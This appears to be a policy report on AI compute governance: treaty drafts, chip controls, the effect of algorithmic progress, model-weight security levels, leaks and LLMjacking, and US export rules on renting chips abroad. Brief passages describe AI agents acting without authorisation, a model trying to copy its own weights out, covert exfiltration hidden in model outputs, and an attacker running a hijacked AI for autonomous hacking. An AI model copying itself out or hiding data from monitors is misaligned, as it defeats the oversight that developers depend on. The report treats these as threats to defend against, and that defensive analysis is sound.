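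Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. This concentration makes counting easier, because five American companies could account for most of the stock. It also means that an equal percentage cut everywhere would take far more compute from the United States than from any other country. The title of Epoch's article on the frontier labs suggests that the companies building the most advanced models do not use most of the chips. A general cut would therefore fall largely on other work, unlike a cut in warheads, which have no other use.

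Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at "typically only a few years". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the chips OpenAI rents stay in its fleet for several years. Governments could in principle stop production and wait for the stock to wear out, but the stock would shrink slowly at first because most of the chips are new. If every chip lasts exactly four years and the stock has been tripling every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old. Once production stops, 2.5 per cent of the chips retire in the first year, 7.5 per cent in the second, 22.5 per cent in the third and 67.5 per cent in the fourth. In practice the stock would probably last longer. Owners retire many chips because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, and they would have less reason to retire them if no newer ones were on sale.

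### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, is the most detailed of its kind, and it would leave nearly all existing chips intact. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its executive council, where each could block any decision. A technical body would do the daily work.

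The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the training code, open the data to supervised inspection, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any further training of existing models would count as post-training and be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

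The ban would apply to training runs well below the frontier. Its limit is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in California's law, and about 320 H100s could reach it in three months. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can tell in advance at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because they expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms will let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more powerful model.

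Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half speed need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner below the threshold could do small runs freely, but a forbidden run would be very slow. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into larger facilities but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Each country would update its register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead.

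Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but only for countries in the agreement. The council could limit annual production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion" for approved uses. The draft combines a moratorium on large training runs with consolidation and an optional cap on production. A country that kept to the agreement would not have to give up any chips, but the council could demand that a violator give up AI hardware. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and either send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or have them disabled.

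The exemptions are broad. The technical body could allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. Military and intelligence data centres could face less intrusive inspections. People could keep running existing models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in their draft are best guesses and that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Because the agreement would leave the chips intact, a government that broke it might have a short breakout time (the time it needs to reach the forbidden capability). Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them could extend this to a decade or more. They doubt that this is worth losing the chips' useful work, since they believe governments can track the hardware. However, they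 expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find, while sites with 10,000 should be fairly easy. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

The draft's most serious gap concerns existing models. If one of them is dangerous simply to run, or can do much of the work of AI research, a limit on training comes too late. Inspectors would then have to check what the models in each data centre are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously raise this problem. The draft depends heavily on that judgement, now more than a year old.

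*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits and 16-chip threshold as the MIRI version. It differs mainly in who decides. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, in which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and most decisions need a simple majority. If the agency does not answer a request for a monitored run within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. In the MIRI version, no such run can start without American and Chinese signatures. That requirement may make the MIRI version easier for the two governments to accept, but a quarrel between them could also halt permitted research.

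### The Pause Button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, first published in June 2025, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues start from the hardware. Most of them are independent researchers, and they took most of their mechanisms from earlier MIRI work. Their "Compute Pause Button" is a set of chip controls that would let governments stop training runs above a threshold. They do not set the threshold but mention 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit, as a typical figure in regulatory proposals.

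Offline licensing could shrink the usable stock of chips without destroying any. Each licence would allow a chip a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtained a new licence. The licence could arrive on a physical device, so the scheme would also work in a data centre with no internet connection. The licensing authority could idle chips by refusing renewals and revive them later. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that engineers could build a version based on the chips' existing software within a year, but a well-funded owner could probably tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would need several years of research.

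Because the stock grows so fast, new chips quickly outnumber old ones. If factories built licensing into every new chip from a certain date and the stock kept tripling each year, two thirds of all chips would have licensing a year later. Scher and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the stock. Their concern is justified, since twenty million old chips could do more than 600 training runs of 10^26 FLOP side by side in three months.

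Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose production quotas like those of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets how much of a controlled drug companies may make each year. A quota shrinks the stock of chips only if it is smaller than the number retired that year. Few chips are retired while most are new, so in practice a quota would slow or stop the stock's growth.

The proposal also includes "model locking", in which chips would encrypt a model's weights during training so that only approved chips with the right key could run it. Al Ramiah and colleagues see this as a way to control a model's release. In principle it would also allow deletion, because destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless at once, wherever it was. That would work only for models that had been locked from the start and whose weights had never been extracted in readable form. The original developer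 could still misuse the model while it held the key, and the hardware is one to five years of research away.

Other parts of the proposal are already becoming less effective. A limit on the speed of connections between chips would once have made large clusters useless for training. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind researchers who trained a model across distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and little loss of performance. A developer could also split a large run into pieces that each stay under a chip's budget.

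### Cutting chips while algorithms improve

Neither proposal requires a steady reduction of the world's stock of chips. It is still worth working out what one would achieve, since reduction is the most familiar form of nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold every year. Define the effective capacity E of the stock as its size S multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A, with A = 1 at the start. If governments cut the stock by a fraction c each year while algorithms become a times as efficient, then each year

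E grows by a factor of (1 − c) × a.

Suppose the amount of training each chip can do triples every year. If the stock of chips is cut by 10 per cent a year, which would be a large reduction by the standards of nuclear arms control, the amount it can train still grows by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 each year. Holding that amount level would require removing 1 − 1/3, or two thirds, of the remaining chips every year.

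| Years | Chips after cuts of 10% a year | Effective capacity, compared with the start | Chips that would keep effective capacity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 1 | 20 million |
| 1 | 18 million | 2.7 | 6.7 million |
| 2 | 16.2 million | 7.3 | 2.2 million |
| 3 | 14.6 million | 20 | 740,000 |
| 5 | 11.8 million | 143 | 82,000 |

By the same formula, most of what governments could gain by limiting chips would come from stopping the stock from growing. The stock tripled in 2025, so if algorithms also became three times as efficient, effective capacity grew ninefold. Freezing the stock would reduce that growth to threefold, and also cutting the stock by 10 per cent would reduce it only to 2.7-fold.

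A single large cut in the stock of chips gives governments time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they make up for a 10 per cent cut in about five weeks, a halving in less than eight months and a 90 per cent cut in about two years. Two years might be valuable if governments used them well.

These figures are illustrative, and the real effect could be smaller or larger. The threefold estimate describes past training methods and may not hold. Researchers also use chips to test new algorithms, so a smaller stock would probably slow algorithmic improvement and make the necessary cuts less extreme. But a developer needs only a tiny part of the world's stock. If governments destroyed 99 per cent of it, the remaining 200,000 H100-equivalents could still do six training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once in three months. Until the cuts were almost complete, who held the remaining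 chips and how they used them would matter more than the total.

Al Ramiah and colleagues respond to improving algorithms by lowering the threshold. An expert panel would meet regularly and could reduce the permitted FLOP whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. None of their controls limits research. Lowering the threshold would work for a few years at most. If the MIRI limits had to fall threefold a year, the threshold for banning training would drop from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, and the 16-chip threshold would drop to 0.6 of an H100. Inspectors would then have to keep track of single chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

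They therefore want to restrict the research itself, which they concede is "normally a bad idea". The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Their reasons include sudden jumps as well as steady improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, nearly two years' progress in one step, and a jump like that might give governments little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that a limit on compute would hardly affect it.

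If the ban held and efficiency stopped improving, a 10 per cent cut in chips would lower effective capacity by 10 per cent. Even if the ban only slowed algorithmic improvement from 200 per cent a year to 11 per cent, a yearly 10 per cent cut in chips would be just enough to keep capacity level.

It is much less clear whether governments could enforce restrictions on AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview, and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and many useful results are already public. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project but admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach undetected.

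## Securing model weights against theft

Limits on chips and training runs would leave existing models with their developers, and any of those models could still leak. Nuclear officials could lock uranium in a store and count it, but model weights are useless while locked away. To serve customers, a developer has to load them onto thousands of chips in buildings with internet connections, while engineers keep changing the surrounding software. Securing weights therefore means letting authorised people run and improve the model while preventing anyone from taking a usable copy out of the developer's systems.

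### Guarding a file in constant use

Model weights are easier to protect in storage, because a thief who copies an encrypted file also needs the key. But chips cannot compute efficiently with encrypted numbers, so the weights normally sit in readable form in the chips' memory whenever the model is running. A developer that runs 2,000 copies of a model has the complete file in 2,000 places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the company's own use, the sale of answers over the internet, and installation on a customer's machines. Each setting can hold the whole file, so a thief only needs to get into the least protected one.

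One remedy is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside itself and runs only programs with an approved cryptographic signature, so a hacker who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. Another is to let staff use the model without access to the weight file. Most of them need to send it questions or adjust its training, which they can do through a narrow interface that has no command for copying the weights out.

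Detectors at the door of a uranium store can pick up radioactive metal as it leaves. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is a limit on how fast data can leave. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the copy would take nearly 12 days, and at 10 kilobytes per second it would take more than three years. The one-megabyte limit would still leave room for a model to write 100,000 words a second for its customers, because that much text takes up only about 600 kilobytes. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic to make its model weights harder to steal.

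A thief inside the system could still hide pieces of the file in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for this hidden data, to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. This is the closest thing weights have to the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, but it can only catch a theft in progress, and no later count will reveal that a copy was taken. A thief can also save time by storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one, which halves the file, often with little loss of quality.

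### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing the building by force. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

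| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Login with a second factor, records of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that prevents copying, two independent layers of defence |
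| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A fully isolated network except for serving customers, only the most trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Even the strongest security levels are meant to stop only most attacks of a given kind. The attackers RAND describes for SL4 include states that can mount such operations more than a hundred times a year. For illustration, if a system stopped 95 per cent of attempts and faced 20 independent ones, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, which would be enough for the weights to be stolen.

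Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee with debts. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2 because that level does not cover them.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed least about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted on restricting access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Supporters of the limit on outgoing data called it very useful and nearly free, but opponents said it would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Both sides may be right about different settings, since a service that sends out text needs little bandwidth,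 while researchers move whole versions of a model between buildings.

### What companies have promised

Outsiders know little about where the companies stand on this scale. In *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk given in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below the rest. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with laboratories' security staff. If she was right, a determined intelligence agency could probably have taken the weights of any leading American model.

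Companies state their security commitments in frameworks that match protections to a model's dangerous abilities. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, compared two of the 2025 frameworks in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies revise their frameworks, so the commitments may have changed.

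The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar spread across the industry. Some developers have promised to secure weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public commitment. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, first applied to a model in May 2025, aimed to stop most non-state attackers but not states or the most sophisticated insiders. SL3 on the RAND scale covers all insiders, so a company can describe its security as strong against criminals and still fall short of that level.

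Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend less on security than the public would want. First, a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model. For example, if a foreign state hid a back door in the model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Second, competition penalises developers that slow down for security when their rivals do not.

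For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to identify the most important priorities. The top choice was a government policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, because no company can withstand a state alone. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights came eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from its recommendations. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked for bias, but the conflict is a reason for caution when the same firms describe the problem as urgent.

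### The price of the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026 Thiergart's task force published a first draft of what it would take, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The defender would run the model on a network with no outside connections and keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building. Engineers would have to test and sign every program before it ran there. Large transfers between enclaves would go by courier on encrypted drives.

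These rules would slow the work considerably. Developers increasingly spread training over several sites that constantly exchange data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may become infeasible. They suggest that the sites might exchange drives once a day. Staff with unescorted access would need the strictest vetting and would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

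Customer access is harder to secure. Their draft is meant mainly for a company that gets most of its model's value from internal AI research, so the isolated network has no outside users. RAND has since studied the case with outside users. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers could build SL5 centres for running finished models today with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, which leaves ordinary commercial services, the main source of revenue from the weights, without a solution.

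Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. He proposes that the American government own them and that companies help run them, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A small prototype for running models would come first. For comparison, Nunn-Lugar, which paid for destroying missiles and submarines as well as guarding material, began with about $400 million a year.

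In her talk, Thiergart gave reasons to doubt that companies would accept the remaining burdens. Foreign citizens make up much of the laboratories' technical staff, and American security clearances take too long for the industry. Limiting each employee to part of the information would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She wanted new vetting systems instead, and said the effort was probably about three years late.

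Thiergart and colleagues want any laboratory to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies would not have to pay all these costs now, but work on the slowest parts, such as buildings and chips, would have to start early. They say current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, the protection of the weights depends partly on the server's ordinary processor, and commercial designs do not defend against someone who opens up the hardware. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, adds that security is cheaper if builders include it from the start. Companies are now building data centres at record speed, many of them outside the United States, where IAPS expects them to be especially vulnerable.

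Official standards are at an early stage. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), the American government's standards agency, included a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a first public draft of NIST recommendations from around the same time. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns against copying the rules for office computers. Monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data moving between AI chips, and a company that suspects a break-in loses costly computing time if it shuts machines down to investigate.

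Securing the weights would still leave much of the know-how behind them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways training methods can leak and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting them. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these methods.

### Leaks, thefts and stolen access

The two best-known leaks of model weights involved people who had been given access, not a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a link to the files online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model, as the company's chief executive confirmed. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked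 irreversibly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, though it mentions break-ins at leading companies, including one into Microsoft's email. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, but that theft is not known to have involved weights.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. RAND notes that most intrusions by well-organised attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and the officials it interviewed said that most of the top state operations they knew of never became public. A spy service that stole a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

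In late September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to list all known attempts by China or other hostile parties to access their model weights. In the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper wrote that few cases of weight theft were known and named none. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of distillation, but that requires only the models' outputs, not their weights.

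Stolen access is far more common than stolen weights. Criminals take passwords or keys to a model that someone else pays for, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google's threat analysts found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account.

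The security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes one attacker who sent the decoy complete instructions for finding and breaking into other computers, allowing up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of a hijacked service would pay for the computing, and the attacker would stay anonymous.

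A victim of LLMjacking can shut the thief out by changing the account's key, but nobody can cut off a thief who has stolen the weights themselves. Google's analysts reported that criminals and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group, break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models there. A weights thief could get chips the same way, at least for small-scale use, so the need for chips is less of a barrier than the rental price suggests.

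The threat now also includes AI agents that act without authorisation, and the SL5 draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider.

### Would rivals help guard each other's weights?

The United States paid to guard Russian uranium because both governments feared the same thieves. Similarly, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that all states have an interest in keeping powerful weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. A criminal group could use a model stolen in Shanghai to attack American hospitals, or one stolen in California to attack Chinese ones. Since the chance of a leak depends heavily on the most careless holder, a country might reduce the danger more by spending money to secure a rival's weakest laboratory than by spending the same amount at home.

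With model weights, unlike uranium, the country helping to secure them would also be one of the most likely thieves. The United States had more weapons material than it needed, so Russia had little reason to fear that American advisers would steal uranium. But any intelligence service would want a rival's best model, and would need only one copy. In his letters, Khanna warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click. Few members of Congress would vote to fund sending Chinese engineers into an American data centre, or expect Beijing to admit American engineers to its own.

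Security help also exposes secrets. To fix a laboratory's defences, an adviser has to learn how its network is set up, who has access and where the weaknesses are, which is the information an attacker would most want. The adviser might also see training methods on a screen. Russia's atomic ministry addressed a similar concern by starting joint work at plants with low-enriched uranium. The equivalent would be to start with data centres that run only older models, but advisers might still learn about practices and software that the company uses everywhere.

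Equipment is another obstacle. Congress required the Nunn-Lugar program to buy American goods, and Russia tolerated them. SL5 allows only hardware and software that the organisation makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source, which would rule out locks and monitoring systems from a rival power.

Some governments may not want their rivals' AI projects to be secure. *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that states should deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, and that such sabotage is relatively easy. SL5 is meant to protect a model from tampering and disruption as well as theft, so a rival at SL5 would be much harder to sabotage, and so to deter. Guarding Russian storerooms did not weaken American deterrence in this way. Some security measures do not interfere with sabotage, however. A limit on outgoing data, for example,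 hinders a thief but does not stop an attacker who only wants to switch off the power.

Rival countries can help each other secure model weights in some ways that reveal little about themselves. The RAND levels and the SL5 draft are public, so a Chinese laboratory can use them. Governments could warn each other when they see a criminal group preparing to attack a laboratory, though a warning may reveal how they found out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and tell human inspectors only whether it breaks a rule. The same method might work for security checks if both sides trusted the reviewing system. Commercial rivals have already cooperated on security, with staff from both Anthropic and OpenAI contributing to the SL5 draft, but these companies work under the same government and fear the same foreign spies.

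Recent approaches to Chinese laboratories have focused more on verifying an agreement than on protecting weights. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, a news agency report from 30 September 2026, describes letters in which Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI whether they would join American and Chinese working groups on verification and allow independent inspections. The companies had not answered his previous letter, in which he asked them to slow development, by its 22 September deadline. Help with protecting weights may also matter less to them than to an American company, since Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models.

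## Keeping advanced chips from new entrants

Guarding weights does not stop a newcomer from training its own model. Training one takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so controlling who can get them is the closest thing AI has to non-proliferation. The United States began restricting exports of these chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. China is an odd target for a non-proliferation policy, since its companies already build models not far behind the American ones. The controls therefore resemble CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, as much as they resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But they now also limit how many chips reach Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf, where real newcomers might appear.

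### Chips and uranium

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes the most detailed nuclear comparison. It likens training a model to enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that few can make and both happen at large, expensive sites that outsiders can see. The key companies in the chip supply chain are in the United States and four of its partners: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Building that supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars, so Belfield doubts that anyone will soon duplicate it. He and his colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, which means governments could control them without restricting phones and laptops.

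Chips also go out of date. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a stockpile built in 1980 is still intact. A developer that cannot buy new chips falls behind within a few years as its competitors move to faster ones. Cutting off supply should therefore hurt a chip buyer sooner than a uranium buyer, though the old chips keep working.

Belfield acknowledges that his proposals assume progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs. He cites a projection that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, on tens of millions of H100-equivalents drawing 5 gigawatts. A run that large would be impossible to hide. He concedes that his proposals would lose much of their value if progress stopped depending on scale, or if developers learned to train well across many scattered sites.

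Even if he is right about scale, chips differ from uranium in ways that matter for control. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, so most of the nuclear industry never handles anything that could go straight into a bomb. Chips have no equivalent civilian grade. The same chip can rank videos for a social network or train a language model, and a government can tell the two uses apart only by finding out what the owner is doing.

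Chips have no obvious equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material at which to start worrying. A frontier training run needs 32,000 H100s, but a tenth of that number can train a lesser model, and 16 can run a stolen model. Any threshold for chips is therefore a compromise between missing dangerous uses and burdening ordinary ones.

The largest difference between chips and nuclear material is that people can use chips without possessing them. A power company that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium must still take delivery of the fuel, which customs officers can weigh, whereas a company that rents chips abroad sends its data over the internet and gets back a file.

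### Renting abroad

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, banned sending advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Few people took the ban to cover renting access to chips abroad, and Chinese companies made good use of that gap. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top ten importers of AI chips because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review (2026). Some of the chips probably went on to China as well, but renting seemed to give Chinese companies much the same computing power legally.

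In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months.

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. The announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", the US government's new term for AI chips, which does not imply AI beyond human ability. It also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this wording as a sign that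 the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, certain companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

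Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832,

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96. The 758th H100 therefore crosses the line. Newer chips count for more. By the National Law Review's figures, 334 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough, or 223 B300s, and four cabinets of the latter, with 72 chips in each, would exceed the limit.

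Working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. In three months they could do about 2.3 × 10^24, three quarters of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The threshold therefore allows far too few chips for frontier training, but enough to train a respectable smaller model. A Chinese company could also rent enough chips to run 47 copies of a trillion-weight model, stolen or not, without anyone needing a licence.

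BIS adds up the computing power that Chinese and other listed companies receive at one data centre, or across "linked" centres that pool their work, including centres linked only by software. This should catch an operator who splits a large cluster between two buildings, but it may not catch a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. That customer would struggle to train one large model but could run more than 400 copies of a trained one.

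### Knowing the customer's customers

The rule relies on sellers to find out who uses the chips. According to the National Law Review, a supplier must obtain the foreign data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The duty extends to intermediaries. A supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that an apparently harmless tenant is training models for a Chinese company, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

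Even after chips are sold, BIS treats a data centre's switch from permitted customers to Chinese ones above the threshold as a new "transfer" that needs a licence, even if the centre had no part in importing the chips. Centres already serving such customers had to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they would "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nuclear suppliers have long asked buyers for similar promises about use, as Canada did of India before the 1974 test, but the reliability of these promises depends on how well someone can check them.

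BIS made one exception based on use, for computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts. The operator must report the arrangement and may not use the system to generate anything new. BIS is trying to create the civilian grade that chips lack, but an inspector looking at the servers could not tell permitted use from prohibited use.

Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made in foreign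 factories.

The new rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on model weights that BIS never enforced. The old rule would have let a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half as high, and WilmerHale expects it to affect more companies. The two thresholds are only roughly comparable, because the old one applied to chips shipped to a buyer and the new one applies to computing power supplied to particular tenants.

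The rule has two weaknesses that may matter more than the number. The first is that it governs exports, so the National Law Review concludes that its text does not cover Chinese companies renting chips in data centres inside the United States. The American government can at least see those data centres and could regulate them in other ways.

The other weakness is legal. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for everything in the rule. BIS also maintains that the 2023 wording always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and wants companies that read the wording differently to report themselves.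 Companies that relied on the earlier advice will probably contest this.

### The H200 licences

While one part of the American government was preparing to restrict chip rentals, another was licensing sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and it is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) capped sales to China at half of what the maker sold for use in the United States and required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing and incurred a 25 per cent tariff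 there.

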